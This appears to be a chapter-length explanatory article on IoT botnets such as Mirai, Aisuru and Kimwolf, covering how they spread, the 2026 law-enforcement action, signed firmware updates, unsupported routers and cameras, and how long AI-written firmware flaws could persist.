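When thousands of devices share a weakness, criminals can take them over and use them together as a botnet. Mirai's operators took over routers, cameras and video recorders in 2016, and Aisuru's operators have taken over similar devices since 2024. Both botnets set records for the size of their attacks. None of the studies and reports on them cited here attributes the weaknesses to AI-written code, and Mirai is older than today's AI coding tools, but both cases show the harm that device flaws can cause, whether people or AI wrote the firmware.

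Botnet operators are best known for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users. According to a report on the first half of 2026 by Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from such attacks, 100 megabits per second (Mbps) of traffic is enough to overwhelm a server or website. A single fast home connection can send that much, and Aisuru's largest attack was more than 300,000 times as large.

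### Mirai and its factory passwords

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the botnet from its first hours on 1 August 2016 to the end of February 2017. They monitored 4.7 million unused internet addresses, set up decoys for Mirai to infect, and collected just over 1,000 copies of the program.

Mirai spread by logging in with factory passwords. Manufacturers had shipped devices with the same username and password on every unit and left them open to logins from the internet. Mirai carried a list of 62 such combinations, and each infected device searched for others that accepted one of them. This required no flaw in a parser or settings page. The list contained only 46 different passwords. Six belonged to cameras that the researchers list under HiSilicon, a chip maker, so camera brands may have inherited them with the chip maker's software. Another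 password was "realtek", which is also the name of a chip maker.

The Mirai botnet grew to about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. The study's doubling time of 75 minutes appears to be an average over those 20 hours, starting from a single device, since 16 doublings at that pace take 20 hours. More than 13 of the 16 doublings happened in the first ten minutes. The total then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Restarting a device removed Mirai but did not change the password, so the device could soon be reinfected.

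Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices in September 2016, while half of the attack targets were in the United States. The devices' owners therefore had little reason to act, and many may never have noticed anything. Some of their internet providers probably did act, and evidently a handful of providers could clear infections that hundreds of thousands of owners had left in place. Telefónica Colombia had the most infected devices of any network in September, and by February 98.5% of them had disappeared. The number on the Vietnamese provider VNPT's network fell by 90%.

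On 21 September 2016 Mirai's operators flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites by name, made Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation, whose name servers Dyn ran. Mirai attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, 616 times, more than any other target. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the man responsible later confessed that another Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets in five months.

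### The effect of publishing Mirai's code

Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016, and other criminals soon ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, although one person may have run several of them. The new operators added passwords for more products, bringing the total across all versions to 371. The attack on Dyn came from one of these copies three weeks after the release. This copy grew slightly larger than the original, by a rough measure based on how often infected devices at a large American provider looked up their control servers.

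Another version exploited a software flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. On 26 November 2016 it knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. Bursztein, a co-author of the study, describes all of these routers as compromised, but also explains that the program was buggy and caused the outage while trying to infect them. The whole botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices, so hundreds of thousands of these routers cannot have joined it. The failed infection was probably more disruptive for customers than a successful one would have been, because a hijacked router usually keeps working.

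Antonakakis and colleagues expected later botnets to move from factory passwords to software vulnerabilities. Aisuru's operators did so on a large scale.

### Aisuru and the Totolink update server

Aisuru is based on Mirai's published code, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a website that Mirai attacked in 2016. Researchers first described Aisuru in August 2024, after attacks on a platform that distributed the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), a report by a Chinese security company, lists 14 flaws that Aisuru used to spread to cameras, video recorders, routers and other equipment. Most were already public, three had catalogue numbers from 2013, and one was in Realtek's Jungle SDK.

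An anonymous source told XLab that in April 2025 a member of the group behind Aisuru broke into the firmware update server of Totolink, which makes low-cost routers. The intruder changed the server's settings so that routers looking for an update downloaded and ran the botnet's program instead. Aisuru soon grew to more than 100,000 devices.

The account calls for caution, because XLab could not confirm who the people involved were and the source wanted to see the botnet dismantled. But other evidence supports it. The group created a download address on 25 April, and within about a month it was among the 700,000 most popular domains in the world. That ranking is consistent with a very large number of devices contacting the address, though it doesn't show how many were Totolink routers. The group's rivals also leaked a screenshot of what they presented as Aisuru's control panel, with more than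 300,000 active devices. Totolink's server no longer has the vulnerability, but the botnet remained at around 300,000 devices, because securing the server doesn't clean routers that are already infected.

Aisuru's attacks grew quickly. An attack on KrebsOnSecurity in May 2025 reached 6.35 terabits per second (Tbps, or trillions of bits per second). XLab recorded 11.5 Tbps in September, and on 6 October a test lasting a few seconds reached 29.6 Tbps. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives the record as 31.4 Tbps, set in late 2025. Antipov (2026) notes in *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма*, a Russian article on Cloudflare's data, that this attack lasted only 35 seconds. Nobody can respond by hand in that time, so the target needs automatic protection already in place.

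The record attack, at 31.4 Tbps, was about 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs. Mirai had roughly 330,000 infected devices on the day of that attack, so each sent an average of about 2 Mbps if all of them took part. To reach 31.4 Tbps, Aisuru would have needed about 105 Mbps from each of 300,000 devices, or 16 Mbps from each of two million. Each device therefore probably sent many times more traffic than in 2016, and faster home connections are a likely reason. In an attack on 8 October, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American internet providers. A vulnerable router can become more dangerous to others when its owner gets a faster connection, even if its firmware never changes.

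The October attack sent over 15 Tbps of traffic to TCPShield, which protects more than 50,000 Minecraft servers. Afterwards OVH, which connected TCPShield to the internet, dropped it as a customer. The traffic from infected home devices also slowed the connections of neighbours with no infected devices. One specialist in protecting game servers told KrebsOnSecurity that a company now has to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity to withstand such attacks.

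### Kimwolf and the devices behind the router

By October 2025 the group was using Aisuru to build a second botnet, Kimwolf, which consists mainly of TV boxes that run Android. According to XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, the two botnets spread through the same scripts and ran on some of the same devices. XLab named Kimwolf partly after wolfSSL, the encryption library discussed earlier, which Kimwolf's developers used in their program.

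Home routers normally block connections that start from outside, so a TV box behind one should not be reachable from the internet. Kimwolf's operators got past this barrier through residential proxies, which are devices in people's homes that relay strangers' traffic, making it appear to come from an ordinary household. Proxy companies sell access to large networks of these devices, some of whose owners don't know their device is being used this way. SecurityWeek reports findings by the security firm Synthient that Kimwolf spread mainly through such networks. A proxy inside the home gave the operators a route to other devices on the home network, and many TV boxes had a debugging service open to anyone who could reach them.

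Flaws that can be reached only from the local network can therefore matter more than is commonly assumed. The old web server in the Wansview camera exposed its files only to people on the same network, but the risk is larger if a TV box in the same home lets strangers onto that network. Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026. Kimwolf then spread more slowly, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), but operators of several other botnets copied the method.

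The operators also sell hijacked devices as proxies. Newer versions of Aisuru measure each device's upload speed, which XLab thinks helps the operators choose good proxies, and Kimwolf usually spends far more time forwarding traffic than attacking. Customers can use the proxies to hide fraud and other crimes. An owner might notice a device taking part in a DDoS attack because the attack can fill the whole connection, but a little forwarded traffic is much harder to spot. A fall in DDoS attacks therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer devices are infected.

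### Why estimates of their size differ

Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, put Aisuru at one to four million devices, far more than XLab's figure. The estimates for Kimwolf vary as well:

| Source | Botnet | What the number refers to | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLab | Aisuru | Active devices | About 300,000 |
| Yoachimik and Pacheco | Aisuru | Estimated devices | 1–4 million |
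| XLab | Kimwolf | Internet addresses in one day | 1.83 million |
| XLab | Kimwolf | Internet addresses in three days | 2.7 million |
| SecurityWeek | Kimwolf | Internet addresses in one week | About 12 million |
| SecurityWeek | Kimwolf | Estimated devices | Just over 2 million |

Much of the variation comes from counting internet addresses instead of devices. Providers regularly change a household's address, so one TV box can be counted several times in a week. Synthient's figures for Kimwolf imply about six addresses for every device. The overcount grows over longer periods. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, although the botnet never had much more than 600,000 devices at once. They avoided this error by counting the devices active at the start of each hour. An address count can also be too low, because two infected TV boxes in one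 home usually share an address.

Researchers also see only part of a botnet. XLab took over one of the domains that Kimwolf's devices contacted for instructions and counted the devices that connected. After someone shut down other parts of the control system on 4 December, more devices connected to XLab's domain, and the count reached 1.83 million. XLab treats this as a minimum because some devices never contacted its domain and others were switched off that day.

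Estimates of Aisuru's size may differ partly because XLab and Cloudflare use the name differently. XLab suspects that Kimwolf took part in many attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru, and may have led some of them. Antipov reports that Cloudflare later gave the same range, one to four million, for the two botnets together. XLab's figure of 300,000 also predates Kimwolf's rapid growth, so both estimates could be roughly right for what they cover.

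### The action of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets together included more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. American investigators seized domains and servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the people suspected of running the botnets. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the main suspects were a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old living in Germany. If so, the weaknesses were common enough for very few people to control millions of devices.

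According to court documents, Aisuru's operators issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid's 90,000, Kimwolf's 25,000 and Mossad's 1,000. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, and some received demands for money. The command counts are as uncertain as the device counts. XLab recorded 1.7 billion attack commands from Kimwolf in three days of November 2025, aimed at addresses all over the world, and suspected that the operators were only showing off. The two Kimwolf figures must measure different things.

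The U.S. Justice Department describes cutting the operators off from the devices but does not mention repairing them. Other botnets can take over unrepaired devices. After American authorities dismantled a rival botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, the remaining groups, including Aisuru's, quickly divided up its devices. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that even a device that has been restarted and cleaned is usually infected again within minutes.

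Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the fall may reflect the March action against the four botnets. The timing does not fit that explanation well, because large attacks increased sixfold in the quarter after the action, and the third quarter still had almost twice as many as the first. Other groups may have taken over the botnets' devices, as they did with Rapper Bot's. Attackers also made more use of methods that trick ordinary servers into sending traffic to a victim, which need fewer hijacked devices. A separate operation by 21 countries against more than 75,000 customers of attack-for-hire services could have contributed to the later decline.

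Smaller attacks became much more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on network connections in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier, and nearly all were below one gigabit per second. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) instead describes fewer but more intense attacks. The accounts may differ because companies that sell protection have different customers and cover different periods. Woollacott also names hijacked cloud servers as a growing source of attacks, so large floods don't all come from household devices.

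New botnets have already appeared, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes Evooo1Bot as a Mirai descendant that turns routers and similar equipment into lasting proxies. Ten years after the release of Mirai's code, Cloudflare still classifies much attack traffic as Mirai. In August 2026 alone, it blocked 57 petabytes of this traffic, about a fifth of everything it blocked at the network level that quarter.

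### When the update channel spreads the infection

Deutsche Telekom needed to be able to change the software on its customers' routers remotely, and Mirai exploited a flaw in the system that allowed this. The same system supported automatic updates, so the company could fix the routers quickly with little help from their owners. At Totolink, by contrast, the update server itself spread malware.

An update channel is useful because it can replace all the software on every device of a given model. Anyone who gains control of the channel can do the same, and the owner may see nothing unusual, because security experts recommend installing updates.

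Turning off updates would be a poor response. Totolink's server is the only compromised update channel in these accounts of Mirai and Aisuru. XLab lists 14 other weaknesses that helped Aisuru spread, most of them already public. Bursztein argues that automatic updates should be mandatory because few owners install updates by hand. Antonakakis and colleagues also recommend automatic updates, with cryptographic checks to verify that they are genuine.

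### How signed updates work

The usual check is a digital signature, which protects a device even if the image arrives from a server under someone else's control. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and stores the public key in every device.
2. For each new version, it computes a hash of the firmware image. This is a short number that acts as a fingerprint, and changing even one byte of the image produces a different hash.
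3. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and publishes the signature with the image.
4. The device downloads both, computes the hash for itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If it doesn't match, the device deletes the image without installing it.

RSA, a widely used signature method, can be shown with very small numbers. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key 7, and suppose an image has the hash 5. The manufacturer raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

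5⁷ mod 33 = 78,125 mod 33 = 14.

The signature is 14. The device raises it to the power of 3 and again takes the remainder:

14³ mod 33 = 2,744 mod 33 = 5.

This equals the hash, so the device accepts the image. If an intruder alters the image and its hash becomes 6, the old signature still gives 5 and the device rejects the image. The intruder would need the signature 30, which is normally calculated with the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could find it by trying all 33 possibilities, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Real systems also pad the hash to prevent mathematical shortcuts.

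A complete signature check would have stopped the Totolink attack, because the attackers controlled the server but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have a signing key. XLab does not say whether the routers checked signatures, but any check they made evidently did not cover the script they ran from an address the attackers had set up. The signature has to cover everything the router runs during an update, including small scripts that prepare the installation.

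The code that makes the check can also be faulty. In this simplified example, the device verifies the signature but ignores the answer:

```c
verify_signature(image, signature, public_key);
install(image);
```

It installs every image, genuine or not. The correct version stops when the check fails:

```c
if (verify_signature(image, signature, public_key) != OK)
    return -1;
install(image);
```

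Both versions install genuine updates, so an engineer who tests only those will not notice the difference. Ignored return values were common in Shahid and colleagues' tests of AI-written code, and here the mistake would make the signature useless. A manufacturer should therefore test its update code with altered images as well as genuine ones, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Even a correct signature check proves only that the holder of the private key signed the image. The image may still contain vulnerabilities. It may also be an old version with a known flaw, so a device should remember the version it is running and refuse to go back to a less secure one. If an intruder changes the code before the manufacturer signs it, the signature will be valid. This happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, whose customers installed an altered version of its network-management software as a genuine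 update. Signed updates would not have stopped the original Mirai either, because it logged in with a password and never used the update system.

Kimwolf's operators have their devices check a control server's signature before accepting its commands, which makes the botnet harder for rivals or police to take over. XLab could count the devices that contacted a domain XLab controlled, but without the private key it could not command them to stop.

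### If someone steals the signing key

A thief with the private key can sign any image, and every device that trusts the matching public key will accept it. The thief still has to deliver the image, for example by breaking into the update server, so if the key is kept on a separate system, one break-in is not enough. Many companies store signing keys in special hardware that produces signatures without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the computer connected to that hardware could still request signatures, so a careful company also requires a second person to approve each release.

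Replacing a stolen key is difficult once devices are in people's homes. The manufacturer has to send the devices a new public key, but they will accept it only in an update signed with the old private key, which the thief also has. If the thief's update arrives first, it can install a different public key, and the devices will then reject the manufacturer's updates. A device that is switched off during the replacement will keep accepting updates signed with the stolen key until it next updates.

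Manufacturers can prepare for this by storing a second public key in each device at the factory. They keep the matching private key offline and use it only to replace the first key pair. Using separate keys for different products also limits the damage. Separate keys are particularly important for white-label devices, because a supplier that signs firmware for several brands with one key exposes all of them to a single theft.

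Old products are the hardest to protect because they continue to accept the company's key after support ends. If a thief obtains the key then, there may be no engineers left to prepare a replacement and no server to send it from. If the company loses the key instead, nobody can issue a genuine update, even for a serious flaw. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend a secure fallback for when automatic updates stop working, which would probably require the owner to handle the device in person. For a home router, this might mean pressing a button and connecting a cable, but for thousands of electricity meters, it would mean sending a technician to each one.

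## Routers and cameras that stay unpatched

Police can seize a botnet's control servers in a day, but the infected devices keep their flaws until somebody updates or replaces them. The unpatched share is the fraction of devices in use that still run firmware with a given known flaw. For some products, it stays close to 100% for years regardless of what their owners do.

### The FBI's warning about old routers

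In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were hijacking old routers and selling access to them as proxies, as Kimwolf's operators later did with TV boxes. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025), the attackers used variants of TheMoon, malware first found on routers in 2014. TheMoon infects routers without a password by searching for ones that respond to connections from the internet and exploiting a faulty script on them. Some infected routers then search for others. Infosecurity Magazine links the campaign to two proxy services, Anyproxy and 5Socks, and reports that law enforcement appears to have seized both of their domains.

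The FBI said that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer received updates, so the oldest targets were at least 15 years old. The security company Bitdefender notes that the FBI named several Linksys models. The attackers used known vulnerabilities, but the manufacturers had stopped writing fixes for these products, so owners had no update to install.

The FBI told owners to replace an unsupported router if possible. It also advised them to install any available updates, turn off remote administration, restart the router and choose a strong password of 16 to 64 characters. There may be no update to install, and a strong password doesn't stop malware that gets in without one. Short of replacement, turning off remote administration should help most, because the recently infected routers had it switched on. But the flaw would remain until the router was replaced, and a hijacked TV box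 in the same home might be able to reach it.

The FBI's warning signs include overheating, connection problems and settings the owner does not recognise, but a router used only as a proxy may show none of these.

### Support ends before the device does

Household electronics stay in use for five to ten years, but their makers may provide security updates for only two to four, according to Bitdefender figures reported in *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (Pogorelec, 2026). A typical device could therefore spend between one and eight years without support. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* puts the working life of network hardware at six, eight or even ten years. Hui Jun Tay, a researcher there, suggests replacing devices every four or five years. This is sensible security advice, but following it means throwing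 away equipment that works.

Some devices stay in use after their makers stop supporting them. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese service that checks people's devices for security risks and notifies them of what it finds. Among users with risky devices, the researchers identified 106 models of router, network storage, camera and firewall. The makers had stopped supporting 42 of these models (40%), all sold between 2007 and 2016. This percentage covers only the risky models, not all devices in Japanese homes. Owners often acted when they learned that support had ended, but rarely when the problem was Telnet, an old and insecure way of logging in remotely. Advice to replace a device may be easier to follow than instructions to change an unfamiliar setting.

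*TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks hidden in the Tor anonymity network, described a previously unknown flaw in a Netgear router, the DG834Gv5. Netgear had released the vulnerable firmware in 2011 and never updated it, so the flaw had been open for 13 years by the time the paper described it. A video recorder from Xiongmai had been vulnerable since its 2018 firmware.

Buyers usually cannot tell in advance how long support will last. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission checked manufacturers' web pages for smart products, and 89% did not state how long the product would receive updates, according to WeLiveSecurity's *My IoT devices are no longer supported* (2026). The length of the warranty is a poor guide, because support can end before or after the warranty does.

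Specialists also have trouble finding support dates. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) needed them for hundreds of routers and cameras for *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*. Some vendors published a central list, some had a separate page for each product, and others gave no dates, so the researchers had to search resellers' listings and hobbyists' wikis. Dates can also differ by country. D-Link ended support for the American version of its DIR-825 router in September 2015, but still supported the Indian version ten years later. An owner who looks up only the model number could easily find the wrong date.

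### Products that never get a fix

Tay and colleagues measured how many products had no fix. They collected firmware from eight brands and managed to run 3,569 images, from 566 router and camera models, in an emulator. They then tried 54 published attacks on every image, for flaws dating from 2010 to 2025. An attack that works in an emulator usually indicates a real flaw, but a program can also crash because the emulator imitates the hardware badly. So when an attack only caused a crash, the researchers compared it with a crash on a model known to be vulnerable. This and other checks removed about 40% of the initial results.

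One of the confirmed matches involved the Netgear R6900 router. Part of its firmware copies a message into memory without checking the length, the same mistake as in the sensor example. The R8000 contained an almost identical function and crashed in the same way.

Of the 566 models, 312 were vulnerable to at least one attack in some version of their firmware. On 181 models, an attack that no public notice had linked to the model still worked on the latest version, so owners could install every available update and remain vulnerable. Practically all devices with such a flaw stay unpatched, except those whose owners have replaced the maker's firmware with something like OpenWrt.

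Tay and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found about 1.04 million devices of these 181 models online in spring 2025. The true number in use is probably higher, because outsiders cannot identify the model of many routers. However, the search did not test whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable part of each device.

The 181 models are also not a random third of the market. More than half of the firmware images the team collected would not run in the emulator, and the choice of attacks affects which brands appear vulnerable. For example, none of the 34 TP-Link models proved vulnerable, compared with 110 of 161 from Asus. That could mean TP-Link's firmware is more secure or that the 54 attacks did not suit it.

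A Netgear flaw from 2017 shows how a product can go unpatched. A researcher reported four models as vulnerable. Netgear confirmed one of them, dismissed the other three, and found six more. Years later, tests by Tay and colleagues found another five. Netgear patched one of these 15 models. It considered the six it had found to be too old to fix.

The published attack also works on several of the unlisted models, and criminals can try it on any product. But an owner who checks Netgear's notice will see no reason to worry about a model that isn't on it. Tay and colleagues think researchers and vendors should look harder for related products, but they do not conclude that researchers should keep flaws secret.

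Attackers often exploit unsupported products. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, added 181 flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment to its list in 2025. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) classes 42.5% of these flaws as affecting products that were, or probably were, at end of life. "Probably" means the product had received no update for at least two years, which could also describe a neglected product that its maker still officially supports.

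Botnet operators prefer old products even more. VulnCheck reports that 65% of the flaws botnets exploited were in old products, although its own counts (21 of 35) give 60%. The share was 38% among the remaining 146 flaws. Each flaw counts equally in these percentages, whether it is in a popular router or a product that hardly anyone bought.

Attacks on unsupported devices can disrupt businesses as well as slow internet connections. WeLiveSecurity reports that hackers attacked unsupported controllers that regulate the temperature of supermarket refrigerators in France, and that one retail group expected to lose tens of millions of euros.

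### Fixes that stop at the chip maker

In October 2026 Quentin Kaiser, who had found the Realtek flaws, described a similar problem in routers with Broadcom chips. The flaw, which he calls WPSplinter, is in Broadcom's roughly 16-year-old code for WPS, the feature that connects a device to Wi-Fi at the press of a button. Someone within radio range can use it to take over the router without knowing the Wi-Fi password.

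Broadcom told Kaiser that it had known about the problem since 2018 and had since replaced the code. TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026) explains that the replacement never reached many of the routers. Kaiser confirmed the flaw on routers from three of Belgium's four large internet providers and estimates that 1.5 million devices in the country are vulnerable. Other affected models come from Cisco, Netgear, Nokia, TP-Link, ZTE and Zyxel. Extrapolating from an incomplete list of models, TechSpot suggests a worldwide total in the low hundreds of millions.

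Broadcom declined to request a CVE number because it no longer supported the old code. Device makers and internet providers commonly use CVE numbers to find out which components need fixing. Some commenters blamed the router makers and providers for not updating. Kaiser replied that without a number, the warning probably never reached them. Both points have some force, though a maker that had moved to Broadcom's newer software would have removed the old code without hearing about the flaw.

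A CVE number assigned late can have the same effect as a missing one. Attack code for the D-Link DSL-2750U router had been public since July 2015, but the flaw did not get a CVE number until mid-2025, when VulnCheck assigned one because attackers were exploiting it.

Nobody has a good figure for how often fixes get lost between companies. Measuring this would require comparing each chip maker's fixes with the firmware of every product built on its code, and much of that code is private. Kaiser's 1.5 million is therefore best read as the size of one large case. The case also shows how hard it is to distinguish a fix that does not exist from one that was not passed on. Kaiser says Broadcom's 2018 patch for the old code was incomplete, so routers might still be vulnerable even if their maker had merged it.

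### Fixes that owners do not install

Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear published a joint report in October 2026. It concluded that known flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices, according to *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026). If so, getting people to install updates would solve most of the problem.

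*IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) describes a report based on about 10.4 million home routers with security software. Between January and September 2026, the software looked for vulnerable devices on each home network and recorded 6.2 billion observations of a device with a known flaw. That is roughly 600 per home, or two a day, so the software must have counted the same televisions and plugs repeatedly. The total also combines flaws that an update would fix with flaws in products whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

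Televisions accounted for 22.7% of the observations, smart plugs for 22.4% and network storage for 22%. The report also gives 266.7 million observations for plugs, which is only 4% of 6.2 billion, so the percentages must be based on some other total. They also depend on how many of each device people own and how often the software checks them, so similar percentages don't necessarily mean that a smart plug is as easy to hijack as a television.

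VulnCheck's figures are some indirect evidence for Geller's summary. About 53% of the exploited flaws on its 2025 list affected products that were still supported, so the makers could at least have offered a fix. Uninstalled updates are a large part of the problem, but they cannot be all of it, because more than 40% of the flaws affected products that were, or probably were, out of support.

To update a device by hand, the owner has to hear about the flaw and then find the right file. For the Cudy router flaws mentioned earlier, SecurityBrief Asia reports that the advice was to check the hardware revision on the device or in its settings before choosing an update. The same model name can cover several circuit boards, and many owners will never reach this step. An automatic update needs none of these steps. When Wansview removed the old web server from its cameras, owners did not have to know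 that the server existed.

A simple calculation shows how much automatic updates can achieve. Let *w* be the share of devices for which someone has written a working fix, *d* the share of those whose maker offers an update containing it, and *i* the share of those on which the update is installed. Then

unpatched share = 1 − w × d × i.

Suppose a chip maker has fixed its code for 90% of the devices in use, device makers have passed the fix on to half of those, and 40% of the owners who could install it have done so. These numbers are invented but not implausible for cheap routers.

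| Situation | w | d | i | Unpatched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual updates | 90% | 50% | 40% | 82% |
| Automatic updates | 90% | 50% | 95% | 57% |
| Manual updates, every maker passes the fix on | 90% | 100% | 40% | 64% |
| Automatic updates, every maker passes the fix on | 90% | 100% | 95% | 15% |

Automatic updates help a lot in this example, but most devices stay vulnerable until their makers also release fixes. For the WPSplinter flaw in a router whose maker never merged Broadcom's new code, *d* is zero and automatic updates make no difference. The formula also gives the unpatched share at only one point in time. With manual updates, *i* may rise slowly for years as people replace or reset their equipment, while automatic updates can raise it within days.

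None of the studies cited here compares how quickly the same product gets patched with and without automatic updates, so the 40% and 95% figures are still guesses. The case for automatic updates is strong even so, if devices check signatures properly. Automatic updates also let the maker send another fix if the first one fails.

The first patch for a flaw sometimes fails. Zorz (2026) reports in *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)* that Zyxel issued a fix for a flaw in its GS1900 network switches, but switches that had received it were still open to an attack that criminals were using. A survey that checked only version numbers would have counted those switches as safe.

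Such surveys are rare. SecurityBrief Asia found no reliable estimate of how many Cudy routers were vulnerable, because neither the manufacturer nor the vulnerability databases publish the number of devices in use by hardware revision and firmware version. A manufacturer whose devices check for updates automatically could probably work out the unpatched share from its own server records.

### Why attack counts do not count devices

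Security companies publish many figures on attacks against connected devices, mostly because attacks are easier to count than vulnerable devices. Zscaler, which filters internet traffic for companies, blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving such devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras made up more than 93% of the attacks aimed at a specific kind of device (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). Command injection was the most common technique.

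Mirai accounted for 92.9% of the unique malware payloads, the programs that attackers try to install. Zscaler counted each distinct file once, and dozens of groups have been producing slightly different copies of Mirai since its code became public, so the figure does not measure Mirai's share of infections.

The oldest flaw in Zscaler's data was 13 years old and affected Linksys routers. Zscaler's researchers think the traffic targeting it came from scanners looking for routers that might still be vulnerable. Attackers also tried decade-old flaws in D-Link products and in Realtek's SDK. An attempt takes almost no effort, so it may be worth making even if very few of the old routers are left. Attackers use newer flaws too, and started exploiting one in ATCOM office phones soon after someone published a demonstration.

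Attacks on a single target can distort a country's total. Germany overtook the United States as the most attacked country in Zscaler's data largely because one group, operating from Singapore, repeatedly tried to exploit the same flaws at one chemical manufacturer, not because German companies had installed more vulnerable routers.

The British figures for Hikvision cameras are even easier to misread. The security company SonicWall recorded 67 million attempts to exploit one flaw in these cameras during 2025, according to TechRadar. Imagine 100 hijacked devices that each try 2,000 British addresses once a day. In 335 days they make

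100 × 2,000 × 335 = 67,000,000

attempts. The result is the same whether all 2,000 addresses belong to vulnerable cameras or none do. If another 100 devices joined in, the number of attempts would double without a single additional camera becoming vulnerable.

Bitdefender and Netgear's data has the same limitation. Their routers recorded 5.4 billion security events, of which 4.85 billion were port scans, which are automated checks for services reachable from the internet. Most of the rest were 466.6 million attempts to guess passwords. About 455 million of those attempts targeted a remote-access service for Windows computers, so we can learn almost nothing from them about cameras or plugs. Many of the recorded events were scans or attacks that the router had stopped, and the report does not establish how many homes were successfully broken into.

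Attack counts can also miss vulnerable devices. More than a million Belgian routers have the WPSplinter flaw, but an attacker must be near a router to exploit it, so a company that monitors internet traffic would record no attempts.

### Unsupported equipment in US federal agencies

When no fix exists, the only option left is to take the device off the network. On 5 February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made this compulsory for some equipment at federal civilian agencies. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-02 covers edge devices (the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that sit between an organisation's network and the internet). CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that hackers working for foreign governments use unsupported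 edge devices to get into networks and stay there.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the main deadlines. Agencies must update devices immediately if this won't disrupt essential work. They had three months, until early May 2026, to identify which of their devices are on CISA's list of unsupported products. By February 2027 they must remove and replace devices that had already passed their end-of-support dates, and further requirements follow at 18 months. The full schedule runs for 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

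The directive is probably a good model for large organisations because it starts with an inventory, and an agency cannot replace a router it has forgotten about. It also addresses the problem that automatic updates cannot solve, although CISA recommends turning those on as well. But it gives agencies a year to remove equipment that attackers may be scanning every day, and it does not apply to homes, private companies or cameras inside the network. CISA only encourages other organisations to follow it.

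CISA's separate catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities covers old equipment less completely, including only 43 of the 181 flaws on VulnCheck's list. VulnCheck points out that CISA normally adds a flaw only once a fix exists, which tends to exclude products that will never get one. Consumer routers are also less common on federal networks.

### How long an AI-written flaw could last

Suppose a camera leaves the factory this month with an AI-written message parser that lacks a length check. If Bitdefender's ranges apply, its maker will stop issuing updates between late 2028 and late 2030, and its owner will keep using it until sometime between 2031 and 2036. Shops may sell the same model for another two or three years, so some units could stay in use until close to 2040.

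The outcome depends on when somebody finds the flaw. If a researcher reports it in 2027, the maker can still fix it, and most cameras with automatic updates should receive the new version. If nobody notices it until 2033, there will probably be no fix, and every camera still in use will remain vulnerable. The same is true of a flaw that an engineer wrote by hand, so long lifetimes don't make AI-written code worse than other code. They do magnify any difference between the two, because attackers will have a decade to use any flaws that AI tools add, and the benefit of any flaws the tools prevent will last just as long.

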